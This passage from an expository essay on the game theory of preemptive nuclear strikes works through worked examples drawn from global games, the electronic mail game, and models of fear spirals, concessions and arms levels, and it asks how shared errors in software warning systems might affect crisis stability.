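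Most real populations probably fall between these cases. Suppose h follows a bell curve centred on −30 with a standard deviation of 15, so that about 2 per cent are committed hawks and about 2 per cent committed doves. If only the hawks are expected to strike at first, the share that strikes rises only to about 3 per cent, because few other sides are close to being hawks. If everyone except the doves is expected to strike at first, the share falls only to about 97 per cent, because a side that expects almost everyone to strike will nearly always strike too. Both outcomes are equilibria, and which one occurs depends on what the two sides expect of each other.

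If software that estimates a rival's intentions narrowed the range of hostility that each side thought possible in the other, and both sides knew this, the chance of a strike could move from the 50 per cent of the first example to either 3 or 97 per cent. Better knowledge of the rival's preferences would help only if each side was also confident of what the other expected it to do.

Baliga and Sjöström see this kind of fear in several historical wars. In Thucydides' account of the Peloponnesian War, diplomats from Corcyra told Athens that war with Sparta was coming anyway and that it should act first, while diplomats from Corinth told Sparta much the same about Athens. In 1914, Germany planned to defeat France within six weeks, before Russia could fully mobilise. Russia's mobilisation therefore led Germany to attack France, although Russia gave assurances that it was not mobilising against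 Germany.

These cases fit the model but can't confirm it. Baliga and Sjöström admit that historians will disagree about whether fear, greed or honour caused a particular war. They also warn in their 2004 paper that if the advantage of striking first is large enough for F to exceed V, the problem becomes one of deterrence. Talks before the decision, which can sometimes reassure frightened governments, would then be of little use.

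### When fear restrains

In the cases discussed so far, each side has more reason to strike when its rival is more likely to strike. Economists call such actions strategic complements. In other conflicts, the rival's aggression is a reason to hold back, and the actions are called strategic substitutes. The standard example is the game of chicken, in which two drivers head toward each other. Each wants the other to swerve but would rather swerve than crash.

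Baliga and Sjöström give the example of two countries that dispute a territory. If only one sends soldiers, it gains control of the territory with little loss. If both do, they may end up in a war that does each of them more harm than the territory is worth. A country that expects its rival to send soldiers may therefore prefer not to send its own.

In the formula, this happens when c is greater than d, so that meeting aggression with aggression is worse than giving way. Suppose that c is 100, d is 40 and h is equally likely to be anywhere between −20 and 80. If nobody feared the other side, 80 per cent would send soldiers. But each extra percentage point in the chance of meeting the rival's soldiers lowers that share by 0.6 percentage points. The share that sends soldiers therefore satisfies s = 0.8 − 0.6s, which gives 50 per cent. This is the same share as in the first example, but there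 fear raised it from 20 per cent, and here fear has lowered it from 80.

One country may show more of this restraint than the other. If both countries know that one is more hostile on average, the less hostile one is more likely to back down. The more hostile one can then be bolder, which makes the other even more cautious. Baliga and Sjöström find that a difference in hostility before the crisis becomes a larger difference in behaviour during it. Software that made A appear nervous could therefore reduce the danger of war but also encourage B to take more from A.

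Fear of a nuclear first strike can also discourage states from starting a conventional war. In *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict*, Trager (2024) finds in a formal model that conventional war becomes much less likely when either side has an incentive to strike first with nuclear weapons. Presumably states avoid smaller fights that they think could end in a nuclear attack. This would make crises rarer, but it would do little to reduce the danger once a severe crisis had begun.

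The kind of game two nuclear rivals are in depends largely on what a first strike achieves. In the running example, preempting an attack saves A 40 points. If A's forces could survive an attack so well that W and S were equal, preemption would save nothing. A's strike threshold would then rise to 1, and no amount of fear could make striking the better choice.

### If a side can back down

Besides striking or waiting, a government in a crisis can usually give way by withdrawing its forces or dropping a demand. Powell (1989), in *Crisis Stability in the Nuclear Age*, reconsidered crisis stability with this option included and found games that were completely stable despite an advantage in striking first. Powell identified four general conditions that ensure stability and argued that analysts had focused too narrowly on first-strike advantages, which are only one of several factors.

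Suppose A can end the crisis by making a concession, with a payoff of −30. At a 40 per cent chance of attack, A would otherwise strike, with an expected payoff of −36, but conceding is now better. A should wait if the chance of attack is below 30 per cent and concede if it is higher, so there is no probability at which it should strike. If B knows this, it has no reason to fear a preemptive strike from A, and the spiral never starts.

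A concession rules out a strike only if A would lose less than 33.3 by making it, which is A's expected loss at the strike threshold. If A would lose 40, it should strike when the chance of attack is between 1/3 and 1/2, and concede only when the chance is higher. A government that expects to lose power or territory if it gives way may well be in this position.

A concession also has to take effect in time to prevent an attack. Suppose A loses only 10 by conceding, but the concession would stop just a quarter of the attacks that B was about to make. Striking is then A's best choice again once the chance of attack is above about 36 per cent. After an alarm that missiles are in flight, a concession would stop none of them. Powell's argument is therefore more convincing for the days or weeks of a crisis than for the minutes after a warning.

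Stability is also harder to guarantee with more than two powers. Powell (2009), in *Stability and the lack of control*, shows that a crisis among M superpowers will be completely stable if each needs to put the chance of war above (M−1)/M to justify a first strike. For three powers that is 2/3, twice the threshold in the running example. A crisis among three states with the example's threshold might still be stable, but Powell's result doesn't guarantee it.

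Other models from the same period were less reassuring. Wagner (1991), in *Nuclear Deterrence, Counterforce Strategies, and the Incentive to Strike First*, studied threats against a rival's nuclear forces when neither side was fully informed and there was an incentive to strike first. Wagner concluded that it could be rational to try to convince the rival that one might attack as a last resort. Bracken and Shubik (1993) extended an existing model of escalation and found that the solution could switch from no preemption to preemption, depending on the game's structure and payoffs.

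Baliga and Sjöström (2017) reply more directly in *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, because their model lets one side concede after the other has challenged it. Two countries share a territory, and each can challenge the other by claiming more of it, at a cost that only the challenger knows. If only one challenges, the other can concede or fight. If both challenge at once, they fight. A country that challenges alone does best to claim exactly as much as its rival will concede, so war occurs only when both challenge.

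Even so, each side's fear can increase the other's in this model if fighting does little harm and moving first brings a large advantage. A larger advantage makes it worse to wait while the rival challenges, but it also makes it more tempting to challenge a rival that waits. The first effect is stronger for countries that mind losing territory more than they would enjoy gaining the same amount. If fighting does great harm, however, the actions become strategic substitutes, meaning that a country is less inclined to challenge when it fears that its rival will.

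This answers Powell for some conflicts, such as a race to occupy a border region, but nuclear war doesn't fit the conditions well. Baliga and Sjöström observe that nuclear weapons are very destructive and give little first-mover advantage against a rival that can retaliate. The danger of deliberate preemption is probably greatest where a state doubts that its forces would survive an attack and thinks it has too much to lose by giving way.

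Schram (2025), in *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, argues that no state would deliberately launch a strategic nuclear attack on a rival with a credible ability to retaliate unless its own existence was at stake. On this view, the main danger is unintended escalation. In Schram's model, the risk grows the longer a conventional war lasts, because there is more time for accidents, including early-warning failures, and states at war are more likely to mistake a faulty signal for an attack. Backing down could end the war sooner, but it could not recall missiles the other side had already launched on a false alarm.

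## What small private errors do to peace

In Baliga and Sjöström's model, fear spreads because each side knows so little about the other. But peace can also fail when both sides have excellent intelligence and see the crisis in almost exactly the same way. If each side's estimate contains a private error, however small, the payoffs W and S matter and can rule out peace altogether, whereas under common knowledge they do not matter.

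### How certainty spreads from the extremes

*Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (Carlsson and van Damme, 1993) introduced the method behind this result. In a global game, chance picks the payoffs from a range of possible games, and each player observes them with some noise. Each player first rules out any choice that is never best, whatever the other does, then any choice that cannot be best given what the other has ruled out, and so on. For games with two players and two actions, Carlsson and van Damme proved that as the noise shrinks to nothing, this process leaves a single outcome.

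A companion paper, *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games* (van Damme and Carlsson 1993), explains the reasoning with a story from Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if they all cooperate, but any of them can leave to chase hares alone. Each estimates, with a small error, how many hares are in the forest. A hunter who sees enough of them leaves at once, because hares are then worth more than a share of the stag. A hunter who sees slightly fewer would rather stay, but leaves too, thinking that someone else probably saw more and will leave. The same argument then applies to a hunter who sees fewer still. Van Damme and Carlsson describe the extreme cases as having a "remote influence" on all the others.

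The same thing happens in the running example. A side strikes if h + 60q is positive, where h is what it gains or loses by striking a rival that waits and q is the chance that the rival strikes. A's h is −20. Suppose h now depends on something each side estimates separately, such as how well a first strike would work. Each side thinks the other's estimate is equally likely to be anywhere within one point of its own, and both know this. To keep the arithmetic simple, each side treats its own estimate as correct for itself.

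A side that estimates h above 0 strikes whatever its rival does. Suppose A's estimate is −0.5, so A would slightly prefer to leave a peaceful rival alone. B's estimate is then somewhere between −1.5 and 0.5, with a one in four chance of being above 0. The chance that B will strike adds 15 to A's gain from striking, so A strikes. For the same reason, a side with any estimate above about −0.97 strikes. But if every side above −0.97 strikes, a side slightly below that has reason to strike too.

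A similar chain of reasoning starts from low estimates of h. A side that estimates h below −60 waits even if an attack is certain. A side whose estimate is slightly above −60 also waits, because its rival's estimate may well be below −60, in which case the rival will wait.

| Steps of reasoning | A side must strike if its estimate of h is above | A side must wait if its estimate of h is below |
|---|---|---|
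| 1 | −1.0 | −59.0 |
| 10 | −8.4 | −51.6 |
| 34 | −20.2 | −39.8 |
| 100 | −28.9 | −31.1 |
| Limit | −30 | −30 |

The two lines meet at −30 because a side whose estimate is exactly on the dividing line thinks there is an even chance that its rival will attack, which adds 30 to the gain from striking.

A's estimate is −20, so after 34 steps of reasoning A has to strike, even though it is certain that B's estimate is between −21 and −19 and therefore that B, like A, prefers peace to a successful first strike.

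More accurate sensors would not help. If the largest gap between the estimates were a tenth of a point, each step would be about a tenth as long and A would need about 330 steps instead of 34, but the lines would still meet at −30. In *Global Games*, Morris and Shin (2000) find the same in a similar example where two people decide whether to invest: the dividing line stays in the same place however small the error. They write that a "grain of doubt" about the other player has large consequences, and that van Damme later linked this to Schelling's analysis of surprise attack.

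Morris and Shin point out that players can reach the same answer with a simpler rule, which matters because it is hard to imagine a government working through 34 steps, let alone 330. Each player supposes that the other is equally likely to choose either action, and picks the best response. In the running example, this rule leads A to attack.

The size of the errors matters less than the fact that both sides are measuring the same thing. Van Damme and Carlsson also consider hunters who each have a small, separate chance of coming across a hare. These hunters learn nothing about each other's luck from their own, and two of them can go on cooperating as long as the chance is small enough. Similarly, if A knows that B's h is −20 and that B has a separate 1 per cent chance of attacking because of a malfunction, that chance adds only 0.6 to A's gain from striking, so A can wait. Small errors in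 both sides' measurements of the same crisis can therefore be more dangerous than a known risk of accidents.

### Risk dominance

The outcome that survives this process is what the game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten called risk-dominant. In a symmetric game with two players and two actions, it is the outcome in which each player takes the action that is best if the rival is equally likely to take either one. Both players may prefer a different outcome.

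Van Damme and Carlsson illustrate the difference with a bet. You win $10,000 if another person accepts a similar bet, but lose $90,000 if that person declines. You both do best if you both accept, but accepting makes sense only if you are at least 90 per cent sure that the other person will too. Van Damme and Carlsson think many people would hesitate even if they could talk to each other first.

The risk-dominant equilibrium is the one where a side loses more by deviating alone. In the running example, a side that deviates alone loses V−F, or 20, at peace and W−S, or 40, at war. War is therefore risk-dominant, although both sides would be far better off at peace.

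The strike threshold gives the same answer. War is risk-dominant when q\* is below 1/2, and here it is 1/3.

### The condition for peace

Chassang and Padro i Miquel apply this reasoning to their repeated game, in which peace continues until somebody attacks. In each period, chance determines how much peace is worth, and each side sees that value with a small private error. They put the error in the value of peace but say that putting it in the temptation to attack would make little difference. They then shrink the errors toward zero and let the value of peace approach a single number, so the game becomes almost the same as one in which everything is common knowledge.

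The condition for peace does not become almost the same. With common knowledge, peace is sustainable if

**V ≥ F.**

With slight private error, in the symmetric case, it is sustainable only if

**V−F > W−S.**

In the running example, 20 is less than 40, so peace fails even as the error shrinks towards zero. For peace to hold, V would have to rise above 20, or the payoff from being struck first would have to improve from −100 to better than −80.

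When the errors are tiny, both sides nearly always see the same thing and act alike, so one side almost never waits while the other attacks. But the payoff from being attacked while waiting still affects whether there is peace.

A side that expects peace to break down soon values peace less today, so it is more willing to attack now. The condition above uses the value peace would have if it lasted forever, which is the assumption most favorable to peace. If peace fails the condition even then, war almost certainly breaks out at once.

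For two unequal states, Chassang and Padro i Miquel multiply the two sides' incentives together. Peace is sustainable if V exceeds F for both sides and

**(V−F for A) × (V−F for B) > (W−S for A) × (W−S for B).**

The product comes from multiplying two equations, one for each side at the threshold where it is undecided about striking. Suppose A, at its threshold, thinks B will strike with probability a. If uncertainty about which side has the more alarming estimate is symmetric, B at its threshold must think A will strike with probability 1−a. A is undecided if (1−a)(V−F) = a(W−S), using A's payoffs, and B is undecided if a(V−F) = (1−a)(W−S), using B's. Multiplying the equations cancels a and 1−a, leaving the condition above with an equals sign.

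An equivalent test is whether the two sides' strike thresholds add up to more than 1. In the running example they add up to only 2/3. If B hid its missiles so well that preempting an attack would gain it just 5 points, its threshold would rise to 20/25, or 0.8. The sum would then be 1.13, and peace would be sustainable again. A would be as vulnerable as before, but B would have less to fear from A, so A would have less reason to expect an attack.

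Even when the condition holds, it ensures only that a peaceful equilibrium survives, not that peace will follow. Both sides always attacking remains an equilibrium whatever the size of the error, as it was under common knowledge. This is because W is always greater than S in this model, so there is no extreme at which waiting is best whatever the rival does. Certainty about the rival's action can spread only from the opposite extreme, where striking is best whatever the rival does.

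*Essays on Coordination, Cooperation, and Learning* (Chassang, 2007) shows that private error narrows the range of equilibria in games that continue until somebody ends the cooperation, but need not leave only one. This is one way in which repeated games differ from the simplest global games. The 2007 work contains an earlier version of the general theory, which is set out in *Fear of Miscoordination and the Robustness of Cooperation in Dynamic Global Games* (Chassang, 2010).

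The same work shows that the process can start only if some possible payoffs make one action best whatever the rival does. In a single-round game without such payoffs, always cooperating and always defecting both remain equilibria, however small the errors. In the running example, peace can fail only if there is some chance that striking is best whatever the rival does. That chance can be very small, and it could be hard to rule out in a nuclear crisis, where events may push V below F.

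### A chain of beliefs without end

The political scientists Acharya and Ramsay (2013) reach an even bleaker result in *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma*. In their model, two countries are unsure whether military technology favours the attacker or the defender. If it favours the attacker, each does better by attacking, whatever the other does. If it favours the defender, the game resembles the running example, and each would cooperate if confident enough that the other would.

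Each country gets a private reading of the technology, and higher readings are more reassuring. In the simplest version, one country's reading is exactly right and the other's can be wrong by up to ξ in either direction. A country cooperates only if it thinks the chance that its rival will cooperate is at least p. In the running example, p is 1−q\*, or 2/3, so A waits only if it thinks there is at least a 2/3 chance that B will wait.

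A country whose reading is above ξ is certain that technology favours the defender. Above 2ξ, it is also certain that its rival is certain of this. Above 3ξ, it is certain that its rival is certain that it is certain. A reading slightly above 100ξ gives a hundred layers of certainty. But Acharya and Ramsay prove that if p is greater than 1/2, neither country cooperates at any reading.

A country whose reading is below −ξ knows that technology favours the attacker, so it attacks. To cooperate, then, a country must believe with probability at least p that its rival's reading is above −ξ, a condition called p-belief. The rival's reading is equally likely to be anywhere within ξ of the country's own. If p is 2/3, two-thirds of that range must be above −ξ, so the country's own reading must be at least −2ξ/3.

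The rival has to meet the same requirement. The country must therefore also p-believe that its rival's reading is at least −2ξ/3, which raises the reading it needs to −ξ/3. But the rival needs at least −ξ/3 too, and so on. If the first requirement is step 0, the reading needed after n steps is

**nξ(2p−1) − 2ξ(1−p).**

Each extra step adds ξ(2p−1), which is positive whenever p is above 1/2. With p = 2/3, the formula becomes

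**(n−2)ξ/3.**

This requirement reaches 0 at step 2, ξ at step 5 and 100ξ at step 302. A country with a reading of 100ξ meets every requirement up to step 302 and fails the next one. Since the requirement grows without limit, no reading is reassuring enough to meet it at every step.

Acharya and Ramsay also give a shorter argument. Suppose countries cooperate at some readings, and consider the lowest of these. A country with that reading thinks there is an even chance that its rival's reading is lower, in which case the rival will attack. It is therefore at most 50 per cent confident that the rival will cooperate, which is less than p, so it shouldn't cooperate after all.

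In the example with h, the process stopped at −30 because a lower h makes striking less attractive in itself, so the confidence a side needs keeps falling until it reaches 1/2. The process never stops in Acharya and Ramsay's model, because a higher reading only makes a country surer that technology favours the defender. Once it is sure of that, its payoffs are the same at 200ξ as at 2ξ, so p stays at 2/3. Their result is absolute because good news never makes peace more valuable in the model, though in a real crisis it often would.

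They offer the endless chain as a metaphor for leaders' doubts about how others see them. They think it fits the crisis of 1914 better than that of 1939, when Germany was set on changing the existing order. They add that their model does not show when its assumptions hold in real life. They also find several cases in which talking beforehand fails to restore cooperation.

The dividing line at 1/2 depends on the errors being symmetric. Acharya and Ramsay's theorem requires that a country with a reassuring reading put the chance that its rival has a lower, more alarming one above its own strike threshold. With symmetric errors that chance is 1/2. If each side put it at 70 per cent, the chain could destroy peace even when both thresholds were 0.6. This could be a problem for software that models a rival's warning system. If each side's program were built on the assumption that the other's was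 more alarmist, both governments would need higher strike thresholds to keep the peace.

### When the same reasoning favours peace

If p is below 1/2, ξ(2p−1) is negative, so the reading a country needs falls with each step and the chain no longer rules out cooperation. In an example from Acharya and Ramsay, p is 1/3 and both countries' readings can be wrong by up to ξ. In one equilibrium, each country cooperates whenever its reading is above about 2.15ξ. It is also still an equilibrium for both countries to attack at every reading, so peace is possible but not certain.

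For the reasoning to force peace, there must also be some extreme estimate at which a side does best to wait whatever its rival does. The example with h meets this condition, because a side waits at any estimate below −60. Suppose A's estimate is −40 instead of −20, so that it would lose twice as much by striking a peaceful rival. A's strike threshold is then 2/3, so it needs a confidence of only 1/3 to wait. The same 34 steps that led A to strike at −20 now lead it to wait. Even if A initially expects an attack, it can work out that B will wait too, because B's estimate must be close to A's.

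Baliga and Sjöström call the spiral that starts from the committed doves "benign". If both sides know that neither can be a committed hawk, and the condition for a unique equilibrium holds, both will wait.

When the two sides' actions are strategic substitutes, as in a game of chicken, the risk-dominant outcome is that the more hostile side is aggressive and the other backs down, rather than general peace or general war. But Baliga and Sjöström find that if each side knows its own payoffs, small private errors may not be enough to settle who backs down. If the two sides are nearly alike, there can still be several equilibria.

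Higher-order uncertainty therefore selects an outcome, and the payoffs determine which one. If two warning systems reasoned about each other through long chains, they would push their governments towards war when the strike thresholds were low and towards peace when the thresholds were high. For two powers with well-hidden submarines, W−S is probably small compared with the loss from starting a nuclear war, which would put their thresholds well above 1/2. The pair in the running example is more dangerous because their forces are vulnerable enough that striking first would save a great deal.

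### More weapons

When both sides add weapons, war becomes worse for everyone, including the side that strikes first. Under common knowledge this always helps to keep the peace, because it lowers F, the payoff from striking first. Chassang and Padro i Miquel find that with private error it may help or harm. Peace then requires V, the payoff from peace, to exceed F + W − S, where W is the payoff when both sides attack at once and S is the payoff from being struck first. New weapons can lower S by more than they lower F and W together, which raises the threshold V must exceed.

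The invented payoffs below show how the effect can reverse as weapons become more destructive. V is 0 in every row, and the middle row is the running example.

| Weapons on both sides | F | W | S | V−F | W−S | Is peace sustainable with private error? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | −10 | −15 | −20 | 10 | 5 | Yes |
| Intermediate | −20 | −60 | −100 | 20 | 40 | No |
| Extremely destructive | −180 | −190 | −200 | 180 | 10 | Yes |

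Under common knowledge, peace would be sustainable in all three rows, and increasingly secure from top to bottom.

Intermediate numbers of weapons are dangerous when they make surprise much more damaging. In Chassang and Padro i Miquel's model, surprise makes the attacker's weapons more effective and the victim's less so. Suppose a new type of weapon causes a sharp jump in destruction once a side has enough of it. Just before both sides reach that level, only a side that strikes first can cause the extra damage, so each has a strong reason not to be second. With far more weapons, destruction approaches a maximum, so a side that is surprised suffers hardly more than one that attacks at the same time as its rival, and it gains little from preemption.

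Chassang and Padro i Miquel use this to explain why nuclear weapons seem to have helped prevent direct conflict in the Cold War, while semi-automatic weapons seem to have fuelled civil wars in Africa. In a different model, of territorial conflict, Baliga and Sjöström also find that the probability of conflict does not simply rise or fall with the losses it would cause.

But the reassuring result for nuclear weapons depends on Chassang and Padro i Miquel's assumption that the gain from preemption is smallest when arsenals are largest, which they link to mutually assured destruction. This may not hold for missiles accurate enough to destroy the rival's missiles before launch. A surprise attack with such missiles could leave the victim much worse off than a side that fired at the same time as its rival. That would make them closer to the intermediate weapons in the table, however destructive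 they were.

### Unequal strength

Under common knowledge, military inequality makes peace harder to sustain because the stronger side has more to gain by attacking. Chassang and Padro i Miquel find that inequality can sometimes help preserve peace when there is private error. A much stronger side has little to fear from a surprise attack, and a much weaker side will lose badly whether or not it is surprised. Neither gains much from preemption, so the product of their preemptive incentives is small.

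Suppose the stronger side's payoffs are F = −5, W = −15 and S = −20, and the weaker side's are F = −60, W = −98 and S = −100, with V still 0 for both. The product of the two sides' values of V−F is 5 × 60 = 300, and the product of their values of W−S is 5 × 2 = 10. So peace is sustainable by a wide margin here, although it fails between the two equal rivals of the running example.

The margin disappears if the weaker side becomes too weak. If the stronger side's F rises from −5 to 5, it does better by attacking a peaceful rival than by keeping the peace, so it will attack even if it does not fear being attacked. The weaker side must therefore keep enough weapons to do serious damage to an attacker. Chassang and Padro i Miquel conclude that "restrained superiority" may do most for peace, and that trying to make rivals equal may be misguided.

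Defensive weapons can also create inequality. In a separate paper, Chassang and Padró i Miquel observe that defences limit the other side's ability to retaliate. Under common knowledge, if only one country acquires them, that country has more to gain from attacking and peace is harder to sustain. They find that the effect is less clear-cut under strategic risk.

The argument for inequality may apply only partly to nuclear rivals. In the model, the weaker side stops gaining from preemption only when the other side is overwhelmingly stronger. A small nuclear power with just a few missiles might expect to lose them all in a surprise attack. If firing them first would save it from a much worse defeat, its W−S could be large, and the stronger side would have to take that into account.

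## When the global-games result holds and when it fails

In the running example, small private errors led to war because neither side could be sure what the other had seen. But rivals in a real crisis also see many of the same things, such as televised speeches and troop movements in commercial satellite images. If this shared information is precise enough, the global-games result can fail.

### Public and private information

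Morris and Shin add a public signal to the global game. Both sides see it, and each knows that the other sees it. Its error has a standard deviation of τ, and each side's private reading has a separate error with a standard deviation of σ. All errors follow a bell curve. With payoffs scaled so that a certain attack by the rival adds 1 to the gain from striking, there is a single equilibrium whatever the public signal shows if

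**(σ²/τ⁴) × (σ²+τ²)/(σ²+2τ²) ≤ 2π.**

If the left side is larger than 2π, some public signals allow several equilibria. The second fraction is always between 1/2 and 1, so the left side depends mostly on σ²/τ⁴. If the public error halves, the private error has to fall to roughly a quarter to keep the equilibrium unique. The table applies the condition to the running example, where the certainty of an attack adds 60 points. Errors are in points of h, the amount a side gains or loses by striking a rival that waits.

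| Error of the public signal | Largest private error that guarantees a single equilibrium |
|---|---|
| 20 | 20.4 |
| 10 | 5.5 |
| 5 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 0.06 |

Without a public signal, a side that estimated h to be just below zero had to strike, because its rival might well have estimated it to be above zero. Now suppose a public signal puts h at −20, and that both the public and private errors are one point. A side whose private reading is close to zero will suspect that the reading is a fluke and expect its rival's to be nearer −20. It can therefore expect the rival to wait, so the reasoning that led to war fails at its first step. Peace is an equilibrium again, but so is war, because if both sides expect the public signal to set off attacks, each is right to attack.

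Public information has an outsized effect even when there is only one equilibrium. Suppose the public error is 10 points and the private error is 5. If the public signal puts h at −35, a side strikes only if its combined estimate from both signals is above about −11. If the public signal puts h at −25, it strikes if that estimate is above about −49. A side with a combined estimate of −30 therefore waits in the first case and strikes in the second, only because it expects its rival to behave differently. Morris and Shin call this the "publicity multiplier" and use it to explain why financial markets seem to overreact when central banks state the obvious. In a crisis, an alarming broadcast that both governments know the other has seen could be more dangerous than equally alarming secret intelligence, and a reassuring broadcast could do more good than equally reassuring secret intelligence.

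### Errors that two systems share

Rival militaries are unlikely to share classified data, but both might train their software on the same commercial satellite images or build it on the same open-weight model. The two systems might then misread the same event in the same way.

Readings with a correlated error of this kind are still private information. Suppose each reading is the true value of h plus an error common to both systems and a small error of its own. Neither side can see the common error or the other's reading. Each still thinks its rival's reading is as likely to be higher than its own as lower, so the dividing line between waiting and striking stays at −30. The common error shifts both readings by the same amount. If h is −40 and the common error is +15, both systems read about −25 and both sides strike, though accurate readings would have led them to wait. Agreement between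 two such systems is therefore weak evidence that either is right.

The readings become public only if each side knows what the other's system is reporting and both know that they know this. This might happen if both openly ran the same program on the same publicly available data. A mistake shared by both systems could then coordinate the two sides as a precise public signal would.

Fehr, Heinemann and Llorente-Saguer (*The Power of Sunspots*, 2012) tested whether people respond differently to correlated and shared signals. They had 288 students in Berlin play 80 rounds in changing pairs. Each player picked a number from 0 to 100, and a pair earned most by picking the same number, whichever it was. Picking 50 was the safest choice for a player with no idea what the other would do. In most versions, players first saw a signal of 0 or 100 that had no bearing on their payoffs. In theory, players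 should ignore private signals, however highly correlated, because they can follow a signal in equilibrium only if both are certain to share it.

| What the players saw | Average distance of their choices from 50 |
|---|---|
| No signal | 0.81 |
| Private signals that matched 62.5% of the time | 2.51 |
| Private signals that matched 90.5% of the time | 17.25 |
| One public signal | 46.69 |

The public signal had by far the largest effect, as the theory predicts. But two of the six groups with highly correlated private signals also learned to follow those signals. Officers who knew that their own system and the rival's nearly always agreed might likewise use their own screen to judge what the rival was seeing. The students had only a few euros at stake and no reason to prefer one number to another, so the experiment is better evidence of how people use signals than of when they would attack.

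### Why confirmed messages are not enough

Two governments might try to create common knowledge by sending messages and confirming receipt. In 1989 the economist Ariel Rubinstein used what is now called the electronic mail game to show that this can fail no matter how many confirmations get through.

To adapt the game to the running example, suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that h is +10 for both sides, so that striking is best whatever the rival does. Otherwise h is −20. Only A learns the value of h. If it is −20, A's computer sends B a message. B's computer automatically confirms it, A's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 1 per cent chance of getting lost, and the exchange ends when one does. On average, the computers send 100 messages.

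If B receives nothing, either h is +10 or the first message got lost. B puts the chance that h is +10 at about 92 per cent, so it strikes.

Now suppose h is −20 and A has sent one message but received no reply. There was a 1 per cent chance that the message would get lost, and a 0.99 per cent chance that it would arrive but the reply would get lost. A therefore thinks it 50.3 per cent likely that B received nothing and will strike. This is above A's strike threshold of 1/3, so A strikes too.

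If B has received one message but no reply to its confirmation, it faces the same odds about A, so it also strikes. The same argument applies however many messages they exchange. Both sides attack even though they know that h is −20, know that the other knows it, and so on for almost as many layers as there were messages. Rubinstein found it hard to believe that real people would behave this way after a long exchange.

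The result again depends on the payoffs. If the strike threshold were 2/3, a 50.3 per cent chance of attack would not justify striking, and peace could hold after a single message.

Peace is also possible without full common knowledge. Morris and Shin describe a result showing that both sides can wait if the payoffs are "common p-belief". This means that both believe with probability at least p that the payoffs are as described, both believe with probability at least p that both believe this, and so on without end. In the running example, p is 2/3. Moderate confidence is therefore enough if it holds at every layer, and even near certainty is too little if it stops after a hundred layers.

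A game from Acharya and Ramsay suggests one way to get this kind of confidence. Each country's reading is a whole number, and higher numbers are more reassuring. A reading is correct with probability r and otherwise one level too high. Each true level is half as likely as the one below it. With the running example's threshold, their proof that peace is impossible applies only if r is between 1/2 and 2/3. If r is 90 per cent, a country thinks there is only a 16 per cent chance that its rival has a lower reading, so both can wait at any reading of 2 or higher. Reliable reports on a coarse scale may therefore be safer than finely graded estimates, because the two sides will usually have the same reading.

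### What these models can predict

In 2007 the economists Jonathan Weinstein and Muhamet Yildiz proved a theorem about rationalizable actions that limits what anyone can predict from models of this kind. An action is rationalizable if it is a best response to some belief about the rival that is consistent with the rival being rational, the rival thinking that one is rational, and so on. When the payoffs in the running example are common knowledge, both waiting and striking are rationalizable.

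Weinstein and Yildiz studied games in which every action would be the best choice under some possible payoffs, whatever the other players did. They proved that any rationalizable action becomes the only rationalizable one after some slight change in beliefs. The change can leave the first hundred orders of belief almost unchanged.

An altered version of the electronic mail game shows this. Suppose the unusual case is now that h is −70, so that both sides wait whatever happens, and that each message is half as likely to get lost as the one before. If a side's last message goes unanswered, it thinks there is more than a 2/3 chance that the message got lost. In that case its rival has received one message fewer and, by a similar argument to before, will wait. The chance of attack is therefore below 1/3, so the side waits too. Waiting is now the only rational choice for a side whose last message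 goes unanswered, however many messages have got through.

An analyst could therefore know what A thinks, what A thinks B thinks, and so on through many layers, and still be unable to deduce whether A will attack. The prediction of war in the running example depends on an assumption about the errors as well as on the payoffs. Some predictions don't need such an assumption. If A prefers peace to a successful first strike and preempting an attack wouldn't reduce its losses, waiting is its only rationalizable action, and slight doubts about B's beliefs can't change that.

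The prediction of war is not arbitrary, though. Morris and Shin describe another theorem, by Atsushi Kajii and Stephen Morris, about cases in which the payoffs are almost certainly the ones in the model and both sides start from the same probabilities. An outcome remains an equilibrium, whatever form the remaining doubt takes, if the confidence each side needs that the other will play its part adds up to no more than 1 across the two sides. In the running example, war meets this condition because each side needs only 1/3 confidence that the other will strike, which adds up to 2/3. Rare doubts can destroy peace as an equilibrium, because each side needs 2/3 confidence that the other will wait, which adds up to 4/3. In the altered mail game, if the first message has a 1 per cent chance of getting lost, about 98 per cent of exchanges never end, and war remains possible in those exchanges.

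### Players who stop after three steps

The reasoning in the previous section took 34 steps to reach A's estimate of −20. Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2001), in *Speculative Attacks and Financial Architecture*, cite experiments in which people did not get beyond three levels of beliefs about beliefs.

After three steps, a side knows that it must strike if its estimate is above −2.8 and wait if it is below −57.2. In between, its choice depends on what it initially assumed about its rival. At an estimate of −20, A waits if it started by assuming that B will wait unless B has an overwhelming reason to strike. A strikes if it started by assuming that B will attack in nearly all circumstances. For players who reason only a few steps, the starting assumption about the rival can matter more than the exact number of steps.

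Better sensors also help players who reason through only a limited number of steps, although they make no difference to players who reason without limit. If the two sides' estimates can be up to ten points apart instead of one, each step is larger, and A has to strike at −20 after only four steps. More accurate sensors would make the chain too long for most people to follow, so two governments that began by trusting each other might stay at peace. Software that carried out every step would remove this protection.

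### When nobody knows how good the sensors are

The analysis so far assumes that both sides know how large the errors in their signals are likely to be. This is optimistic for a warning system that has never faced a real attack. Ui (2024), in *Strategic Ambiguity in Global Games*, studies players who do not know how accurate their signals are and judge each action by its worst plausible expected payoff.

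In one of Ui's examples, many investors consider a project that is equally likely to be good or bad. It succeeds only if it is good and more than two-thirds of them invest. Success pays each investor 2, failure costs 1, and staying out pays 0. Each investor gets a private signal that is right with some unknown probability between 50 and 100 per cent. After a bad signal, the worst case for investing is that the signal is accurate. After a good one, the worst case is that signals are useless, because half the others will then have seen bad signals and stayed out. So nobody invests. If everyone knew the signals were useless, everybody investing would also be an equilibrium.

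Ui finds more generally that doubt about the quality of information favours an action whose payoff is the same whatever happens. Neither action in the strike game has a constant payoff, so the result applies only by analogy. Suppose A knows only that the chance of attack is between 10 and 50 per cent. At the midpoint of 30 per cent, A should wait. But at 50 per cent, the worst case for both actions, waiting is worth −50 and striking −40, so A strikes if it judges by the worst case. A side that judges this way strikes whenever the top of its range is above its threshold.

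But if A can reliably end the crisis by conceding, as in the earlier discussion of backing down, its payoff is −30 whatever the chance of attack. This is better than either −50 or −40, so a cautious A would concede. Doubt about the sensors may therefore make a state more likely to back down if conceding would end the crisis, and more likely to strike if it has no such option.

### What people do in the laboratory

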